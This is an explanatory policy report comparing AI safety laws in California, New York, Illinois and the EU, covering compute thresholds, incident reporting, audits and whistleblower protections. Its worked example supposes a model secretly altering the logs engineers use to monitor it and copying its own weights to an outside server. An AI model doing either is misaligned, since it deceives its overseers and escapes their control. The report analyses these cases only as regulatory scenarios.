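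9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight

The legislature chose the topics developers must address and let them decide what to say about each. It did not set a threshold, name a test or require any particular safeguard. For example, a developer could satisfy the item on third parties by explaining that it seldom uses them.

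A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal obligation once it is in the document. Because the attorney general can sue over a broken commitment, companies also have a good reason to word later ones loosely. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may weaken its commitments as long as it does so publicly and gives a reason.

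The November recommendations would change this part of SB 53 more than any other. The state would set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow and require them to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.

### The transparency report

The transparency report is due before or when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This includes a limited release to a few paying customers, but not in-house use or access given to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate the model.

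Every frontier developer, large or not, has to give its website, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most of this appears on an ordinary product page. The useful part applies only to large developers, which must add summaries of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
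- the results
- how far third-party evaluators took part
- whatever else they did to follow their framework

A system card, the document that leading developers already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information.

Developers must publish summaries of their assessments but can keep the assessments themselves private. They may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Because the report can come out on release day, outsiders are not guaranteed time to read it and object before the release.

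The bans on false statements may matter as much as the reports. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large one may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Both bans extend beyond the required documents, so they would seem to cover an executive's remarks in an interview. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt.

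### What goes to the state

Large developers must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" resulting from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months unless the company informs Cal OES in writing of "another reasonable schedule". Because the requirement covers "any" assessment, a company that has made none has nothing to summarise, though it would still be accountable for ignoring its framework if the framework promised one. Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

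All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

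A shorter deadline of 24 hours applies when an incident poses "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". This rule covers danger still to come, and the developer must warn whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police. The opening summary of the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) instead gives the impression that the report goes to Cal OES and covers incidents that involve death or serious injury.

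If a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, the attorney general, and no one else, can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company that barely counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a much smaller share.

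SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that concealed a critical safety incident would violate the law but face no fine under it.

### New York's additions

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Governor Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the earlier text with California's thresholds and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The framework covers the same ten matters as California's, but developers must describe "in detail" how they handle them.

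The best-known difference between New York's and California's laws is the deadline for reporting incidents. New York gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that a critical safety incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California gives 15 days from discovery, and a company might say that it had not discovered an incident until its investigation was over. That delay would be harder to defend under New York's wording.

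New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless they file a disclosure statement that names the company, its offices, its major owners and three contact people. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will collect the statements, publish a list of the companies that have filed, and charge them for the cost of running the scheme. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

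For other violations, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, again only from large developers. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

The most consequential difference may be New York's rule-making power, which has not yet had any effect. The new office can write regulations, and it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as an account of what happened after a critical safety incident. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power, and its only express rule-making role is to recognise equivalent federal reporting rules. New York could therefore widen its disclosure duties without a new statute, within any limits a court finds in the Act.

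### Illinois and the independent audit

As enacted, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires an independent audit of whether a company has complied with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls Illinois the first state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models, though the audit does not assess the safety of the model itself.

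A large developer must hire a third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and can see everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

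The audit report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess its internal controls and explain the auditor's methods. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If those officials ask for access to the report, the permitted redactions still apply. The company chooses the auditor, and that choice is important because the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the unredacted information.

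An audit like this can catch a developer that skips tests it promised to run, but it can't do much about one that promised very little, because the auditor largely applies a standard the company wrote. It still provides some of the checking Hibbard wanted, by someone who does not have to take the developer's word.

California now has rules for AI auditors but no equivalent duty to hire one. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that set standards for audits and independent assessments of AI systems, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Random Lengths News reported that SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

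The rest of the Illinois law combines the other two. Developers must report incidents to both the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that one has occurred. Penalties follow New York's scale and also apply to missed audits. From the start of 2027, Illinois also requires a disclosure statement, which developers must renew every year. Large developers must make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, which would make it easier to compare companies.

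The duty to publish a framework begins only in 2028. The clause on transparency reports has no start date of its own, so it appears to apply a year earlier, even though it refers to assessments that a company makes under its framework. Companies covered by SB 53 will already have a framework.

All three states allow for future federal rules that might replace part of theirs. California may accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule. New York would do the same but would require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it also required independent audits at least as strict in substance as its own.

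### The European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models and adds heavier duties for those with "systemic risk". As adopted, it presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can designate other models, and the Act has no revenue test. Systemic risk covers significant effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread through the products people build on a model, with no minimum number of casualties.

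Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some of these duties. If a model has systemic risk, the provider must also test it, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, secure it against attack, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents can include a single death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

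The Commission published a more detailed Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories write a safety and security framework and, for each model, a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code ordinarily calls for independent external evaluation as well as the company's own testing. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The theft of model weights counts as a serious breach even if nobody is injured, a case the American laws do not cover.

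California requires developers to disclose a moderate amount to the public and rather little to the state, while the EU requires them to give most of the detail to a regulator that can follow it up. The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

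| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Presumed above 10^25 operations, or by Commission designation |
| Public documents | Framework; transparency report | Same, plus a state list of companies that have filed disclosure statements | Same as New York, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of the framework and Model Report where necessary |
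| Confidential reports | Internal-use summaries and incident reports to Cal OES | Same, to the Department of Financial Services | Same, to the emergency management agency; incidents also to the attorney general | Technical documentation and incident reports; under the Code, framework and Model Report |
| Deadlines | Summaries every three months by default; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Same for summaries; incidents in 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | Same as New York | Incidents without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
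| Outside checks | None required | None required | Annual independent audit | AI Office can evaluate models; Code ordinarily calls for external evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |

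### One model, from training to release

Suppose a company with offices in all three states had revenue of $2 billion in 2027. On 1 February 2028, it finishes training a model with well over 10^26 operations, and its staff begin using the model that day. It releases the model to customers in America and Europe on 1 June.

The company's framework is already public when training ends, because the duty to publish one applied before the model existed. The company must also have disclosure statements on file in New York and Illinois, and both states include it on their public lists. In Europe, it had to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would cross the EU threshold, and it probably learned this before training finished.

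The company does not have to publish or report anything on 1 February itself. Its framework has to describe how it reviews its risk tests before using a model extensively in-house, and the company has to follow that description. But it does not have to announce its decision to use the model in-house, or that the model exists.

If the company follows the default schedule, at least one three-monthly summary comes due during the four months of internal use. It goes to officials in all three states, and the public cannot read it. California law lets officials pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, other agencies or the federal government, but the list of what they may pass on does not include the internal-use summaries. New York's office may share its copy with other government bodies.

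Suppose engineers establish on 10 April that the model, while doing ordinary programming work, has been altering the logs they use to monitor it. If the company concludes that this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, it must report the incident by 13 April in New York and Illinois and by 25 April in California. If it concludes otherwise, it does not have to report it. It also does not have to file a report if the model copies its own weights to an outside server, provided nobody is harmed and the model did not deceive its developer in doing so.

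The company must publish the transparency report by 1 June. The report must summarise the company's tests for catastrophic risk and their results, and it may be the first public document to mention the model. If the company had given a few customers early access in April, the report would have been due then. Giving outside testers early access would not have changed the deadline. In the EU, the company must publish a summary of its training content online and, if it has signed the Code, send a Model Report to the AI Office.

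The company must also hire an auditor during 2028. If the auditor delivers a report on 1 November, the company has until 1 December to publish the redacted version. The audit covers the internal-use summaries, so it is the only routine outside check on what the company did during those four months. It arrives at least five months after they ended.

If the company reported the April incident, the state agencies can include it in their next annual reports, around the beginning of 2029. Those reports contain only "anonymized and aggregated information", so a reader might learn that some developer had an incident but not which one.

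## Can outsiders tell who is training the largest models?

In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt wrote that monitoring AGI development would be "next to impossible". They pictured AGI as software that a few people could write anywhere. They asked who would stop a hedge fund programmer from slipping better machine-learning code into a trading system, and they expected hackers to add illegally smart characters to video games. They allowed one exception, that governments might have time to agree on something like the nuclear treaties if severe technical bottlenecks slowed the path to human-level AGI.

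Developers make the leading models in training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust a model's weights for weeks or months. The chips need large buildings, a great deal of electricity and cooling equipment. Outsiders can find all this much more easily than they could find a programmer, though not as easily as they can detect a nuclear explosion. Governments began to use training compute, the total number of operations in a run, to decide which developers to watch.

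### The size of a large run

The length of a training run depends on the total number of operations, the number of chips, the theoretical speed of each chip, and utilisation, which is the share of that speed a chip achieves in practice.

A company with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, would perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second at 35 per cent utilisation. At that rate, it would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, in about 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days. The other figures in the table come from the same calculation.

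| Chips | Utilisation | Time to reach 10^26 (US states) | Time to reach 10^25 (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70% | 17 days | 1.7 days |
| 100,000 | 35% | 33 days | 3.3 days |
| 50,000 | 35% | 66 days | 6.6 days |
| 10,000 | 35% | 331 days | 33 days |
| 1,000 | 35% | 9 years | 331 days |

A company could make a run harder to spot by using fewer chips, but halving the number of chips doubles the time needed. With 10,000 chips, a run would take eleven months to reach 10^26, and few developers in a race would accept that delay. The European threshold is easier to cross unnoticed, since the same chips reach it in a month. Utilisation is hard to judge from outside, because a company can double it and finish in half the time without changing how its buildings look.

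A training site's power use gives a rough idea of how easily outsiders could notice it. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, and a site that size is easy to notice. Ten thousand chips need 15 megawatts, which is less than many data centres unrelated to AI use.

### The federal duty to report, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). The term meant a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. Until the department set its own conditions, it was to require reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was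 trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A hundred chips could reach the lower threshold in 33 days, so the government could hardly have learned of such a run except from the developer.

Companies had to describe their current and planned training, say who owned and held the model's weights, and explain how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until federal guidance on testing existed, the results they handed over had to include any on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

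The order also required anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power, whether or not they were training a model. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second in one data centre, which equals the 100,000 chips in the example above at full speed. A company with 50,000 chips would have stayed below this threshold but crossed the model threshold after about two months of training.

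The order also directed the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. This was the only part of the scheme in which someone other than the developer would report a training run, and it did not cover American customers.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, companies would email the bureau about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the threshold, that they planned for the six months after the filing deadline. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for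 seven quarters before it could stop filing.

Officials would have heard about a training run before it started, but under California's SB 53, the first document about a particular model may come out on the day the model is released.

The proposal also specified how to count operations. Chips usually multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, which the bureau would have counted as two operations. Otherwise, companies using different conventions could have reported figures that differed by a factor of two for identical runs. The bureau also dropped the order's condition that a cluster's machines sit in one data centre, so a developer could not have avoided reporting simply by splitting its chips between linked sites.

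The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that answering the survey would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. The public would not have seen the answers, because the survey's legal basis, the Defense Production Act of 1950, bars publication of such information unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence. The bureau said it wanted to know whether American companies could supply the armed forces with safe and reliable models, and whether the government needed to stimulate their development, which is a narrower purpose than oversight.

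The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The bureau had not finalized its proposal by then. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, told agencies to design a framework by 1 August for developers to engage with the government before they release a model. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* describes that framework as voluntary, and the order does not revive the old reporting duty.

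### Notification in Europe

The European Union still requires companies to report their largest models. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the 10^25 threshold or the company can expect that it will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that companies can expect this as early as the planning stage, because they set aside computing power for large runs well in advance. The notice must include the estimated compute and the method of calculation, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Developers of open-source models must also notify the Commission, according to its *General FAQ*.

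The threshold is a running total of operations. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes it as a number of operations per second, but that would measure how fast the machines are, as the old American threshold for clusters did.

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offers two ways to estimate total training compute. The hardware-based method calculates it from the machines used, as in the table above. The architecture-based method uses the model's design. According to the Commission, training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, multiplied by the number of training examples. A regulator that obtained both estimates could compare them, and a large gap would be a reason to ask questions.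 The guidelines are not binding, and a company that crosses the compute threshold can still contest its classification.

The notice goes to the Commission, so the EU's regulator learns of a run much earlier than any American agency now does. The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to business confidentiality. The public can learn from this list that a model crossed the threshold, but the list need not include how much compute was used or when training began.

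### Registration in New York

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to register themselves, but not their training runs. The state opened an online portal on 10 November 2026, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to use it, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A state office called DIGIT supervises them.

The section of the law reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) mainly requires information about the company. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or did in the preceding five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50 per cent, which few shareholders reach. None of the listed items concerns chips, models or compute. The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", and DIGIT might use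 that phrase to ask about training runs, though a court could decide that it covers only details of the listed items.

The companies will have the computing figures. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from November 2026, advises developers to write a memo recording their computing assumptions and explaining whether the law covers them. But the law does not require them to send the memo to anyone.

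DIGIT's public list of filers shows which companies accept that they are large frontier developers, but not which or how many models crossed the threshold, or whether a training run is under way. The daily fine for failing to file adds up to $365,000 a year, which is little for a company that can afford such a run. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would pursue unregistered companies, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

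California's SB 53 uses compute to determine which companies it covers, but it does not require a company that crosses the threshold to tell the state, and California keeps no register of training runs. If a developer said nothing, the attorney general would have to work out from other evidence that the law applied to it.

### Watching from above

Some of that other evidence comes from researchers with no legal powers. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, publishes estimates of the compute behind well-known models. The Federal Register notice cites an Epoch AI report to support the statement that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" in 2024.

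Epoch also looks for data centres in satellite images and in the permits that builders need from local authorities. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a large AI data centre needs rows of cooling equipment, often on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch's researchers count and measure the cooling units to estimate how much power the site can use, and from that how much computing it can do. Repeated images show how quickly a site is growing.

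When cooling equipment is the only evidence, Epoch allows for an error of about a factor of two in either direction in its estimate of a site's power use, partly because the same fans remove more heat when they run faster. A site that Epoch put at 150 megawatts might therefore use between 75 and 300. At 1.5 kilowatts a chip, that means between 50,000 and 200,000 chips, which would take between 17 and 66 days to perform 10^26 operations. Permits and company announcements can narrow the range.

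Even an exact figure would describe only the site's capacity. Satellite images cannot show who is renting the machines, or whether the machines are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Smaller sites are also easier to miss, and a developer can spread its work over several of them. So outsiders can often tell who is able to train a very large model, which is more than Goertzel and Pitt expected. But to learn who is training one now, they still depend on the developer, a leak, or a regulator willing to share what it knows.

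### What compute does not measure

All these thresholds are based on the assumption that more training compute means a more capable and more dangerous model. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but uses it because developers can estimate it fairly easily. In her comments on the American proposal, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to relying on compute thresholds (Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*).

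Training compute can wrongly flag a model as general-purpose. In one of the Commission's examples, a chess program is trained with 10^24 operations, ten times the guidelines' threshold for a general-purpose model, but the Commission would not treat it as one because it can only play chess. A regulator can correct this kind of error by examining the model. Missing a dangerous model that falls below the threshold is harder to correct, because nobody has a reason to examine it.

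Reinforcement learning makes compute harder to observe. The state laws count the compute it uses, as did the Commerce proposal. But much of the work consists of copies of a model attempting tasks, and unlike the chips in an ordinary training run, these copies don't need to be in constant contact. A developer can spread them over several sites, where they look like any other use of the model.

No threshold for models counts inference, the computation a finished model does when someone uses it. Many recent models do better on hard problems when they work on them for longer, and a company with enough chips can run thousands of copies at once. Two companies with identical models could therefore have very different abilities. The 2023 order's threshold for clusters would have captured some of this difference, because it applied to the machines regardless of how they were used.

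Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. The small model gains much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version signed in December 2025 covered distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million. The final text from the New York State Senate dropped that clause and counts compute in the same way as SB 53, so a company that trained a new small model on a rival's outputs could probably leave out the rival's compute. The EU guidelines are stricter because they also count the original model's compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

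A fixed compute threshold gradually becomes outdated. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same level of ability with fewer operations each year, so the threshold will miss models that would once have needed far more compute. Cheaper chips will also bring more and more companies above it whose models are nowhere near the frontier. The 2023 order required regular updates to its thresholds for this reason. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold.

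Since 2025, outsiders can no longer assume that a company's newest flagship is its largest model. Epoch estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model released about six months earlier. OpenAI has not published either figure. Epoch thinks OpenAI gained more by putting extra reinforcement learning into a smaller model than it would have by making the model bigger.

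This matters under the state laws because the duty to publish a transparency report depends on the size of the model. A company that has trained a frontier model remains a frontier developer, so OpenAI would still be covered if it made one smaller model. But a covered company could release its best model without a transparency report if training it took fewer than 10^26 operations, and would still have to publish one for a larger, less capable model.

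## Are employees who raise alarms protected?

Satellite images can show roughly how much power a data centre uses, but employees may know how a model behaved in recent tests and which safety promises managers have decided to skip. An employee can tell a regulator that the company crossed a compute threshold without reporting it, that a published summary left out the worst result, or that colleagues are already using a model the public doesn't know about. These reports matter even more in California because SB 53 provides for no inspections or compulsory audits. The attorney general can fine a large company for breaking its own safety framework, but will seldom find out about a breach unless an insider reports it.

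In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been making departing staff choose between their money and their freedom to criticise the company.

### The exit agreements of 2024

When researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise never to disparage the company. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, by refusing he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned.

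William Saunders had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI far more capable than themselves. According to the San Francisco Public Press, he later told a Senate hearing that departing staff lost all their equity if they did not sign, and that those who signed could not tell anyone they had. Outsiders therefore could not distinguish a former employee with no complaints from one with a financial reason to keep quiet. OpenAI backed down after Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024. Sayidali and colleagues credit the press coverage, since the law offered Kokotajlo little help.

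In June, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The signers asked the companies for four things:

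- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture that tolerates open criticism
- no retaliation against people who go public after other routes have failed

In July the dispute reached the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the sale of shares and other investments. The Washington Post reported a complaint by whistleblowers that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to the SEC's rewards for tips and get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. An SEC rule forbids obstructing anyone who wants to report a possible securities violation to it. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork. The complaint used the best federal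 rule available, but that rule covers only reports of securities violations, so an engineer who feared that a model could help someone make a pathogen would have had to argue that the company had misled its investors.

Saunders testified to the Senate that September alongside Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and former employees of Google and Meta. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired after she protested a colleague's dismissal, described whistleblowing as "you and you alone against a company making a ton of money".

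### What SB 53 gives employees

SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), gives its special protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". For this purpose, the incidents include the theft of model weights that causes only a loss of property, so a security engineer who guards the weights may qualify without testing models. The Institute for Law & AI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, finds no clear boundary to the definition. It could cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, only the safety team, or only the members of that team who work on catastrophic risk.

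A covered employee may report that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" this, so someone who makes an honest and reasonable mistake is still protected. The report can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate the problem. The developer may not punish the employee for reporting or use a policy or contract to prevent it.

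Large developers must also let covered employees report such matters anonymously through an internal channel. The company must update the person monthly on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could name only one company, OpenAI, that was publicly known to be a large frontier developer. xAI had also passed the compute threshold and is now part of SpaceX. SpaceX's revenue counts towards the $500 million test, so the duty probably applies to xAI too.

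An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the reporting channel, but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation claim. Someone who sincerely reports a weak suspicion may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and dismisses them, even though they used the channel properly. The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies will often be able to work out who made a report, especially if they open the channel to only a few people, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid them to try.

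If a case reaches court, the employee must first show by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not, that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. For example, if a company dismisses a tester with good reviews three weeks after she complained and claims that it was cutting costs, the timing may be enough for the first stage. At the second, the company would need strong evidence, such as a plan to cut her job drawn up before she complained. This rule helps employees because the employer usually controls the records and can nearly always suggest another reason for the punishment.

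SB 53 lets employees sue on their own behalf, but the National Law Review notes that private citizens cannot sue over the law's other duties. A judge may award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. The judge may also issue a temporary order against the company during the case, and when deciding whether to do so must consider whether retaliation would frighten colleagues into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order.

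California's Labor Commissioner can fine companies only up to $10,000 per violation of SB 53's whistleblower protections, according to the Institute for Law & AI, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the law's publication and reporting rules. Damages would therefore have to be the main deterrent. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that SB 53 mentions neither back pay nor compensatory or punitive damages, and that it lets companies send disputes to private arbitration. The omission matters less than it seems to, because SB 53's remedies add to those in California's other laws, under which a dismissed employee can claim damages. Arbitration may be the larger problem, because it can keep safety disputes out of public view.

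### Who dropped out of the bill

Earlier versions of the bill protected more people. The California Legislature's March 2025 draft covered all of a developer's employees, its corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, records that recent amendments had removed contractors, leaving outside testers and auditors without protection. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the bill was rewritten between 2 and 5 September, about three weeks before Newsom signed it. Wiener's spokesman said the rewriting followed discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office would not name the people involved.

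The change matters because frontier developers often hire contractors to test their models. The Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect both employees and contractors who report hazards. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, complained that the protection now extended only to "certain people" reporting "certain kinds of threats".

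Some of the criticism goes too far. The Public Press states that SB 53 protects employees only after someone has been harmed, unless they can predict a catastrophe. That confuses two definitions. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve harm, determines which employees are covered. Those employees may report a danger or a violation, and neither requires an injury. Rosenberg's remark that a whistleblower needs "a crystal ball" also overstates the standard, which is reasonable belief rather than proof. When the Public Press asked Wiener whether the law protects people who speak up before harm occurs, he answered, "I think it would be before or after," which is closer to the text than his critics' reading.

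Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing. He told the Public Press that if too many people could claim protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that the developers had reasonable fears about trade secrets and bad publicity. The first worry applies to any whistleblower law. The second is weaker because SB 53 protects only reports made to officials or inside the company, and the state exempts reports to officials from its public records law. Covering contractors would have meant more reports to the attorney general, but it would not have protected anyone who went to the press.

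Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, argued that California needed no special rule because existing law already covered AI workers. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects every employee in the state who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a superior. The groups also objected that a standard based on danger would be too subjective because researchers disagree about what is dangerous.

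Section 1102.5, the older law, already covers a great deal, and SB 53 makes it cover more. A large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own safety framework or misleads the public about following it, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports that, whatever their job. This is probably SB 53's biggest benefit to employees. But section 1102.5 does not protect employees who report a danger that breaks no rule, which was the main complaint in the 2024 letter. The objection that danger is subjective would be stronger if reporting a danger made the company liable for it. Protecting the report only prevents the company from punishing the person who told the attorney general.

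### Four people at one company

Imagine a large frontier developer in San Francisco that is about to release a new model. Four people connected with it learn something worrying.

A risk assessor might find that a model can coach a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, while her managers plan to release it without the extra safeguards the company's framework promises in such a case. She would clearly be a covered employee under SB 53 and could report both the danger and the broken promise to her superior, through the internal channel or to the attorney general. Telling a member of Congress would be less safe, because the law does not say whether "federal authority" includes one. If the framework had promised no safeguards, she would probably have to rely on the danger alone, which would have to meet the 50-person threshold. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would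 not count.

A contract red-teamer makes the same discovery on a three-month assignment. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects him, because both cover only employees. The company can end his contract the day he complains. If he had worked full time for the company for years, he might persuade a court that he was an employee. SB 53 prevents the company from silencing its covered employees by contract, but it does not limit a contractor's confidentiality agreement. Like any member of the public, he could report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, but a dangerous test result is not yet an incident.

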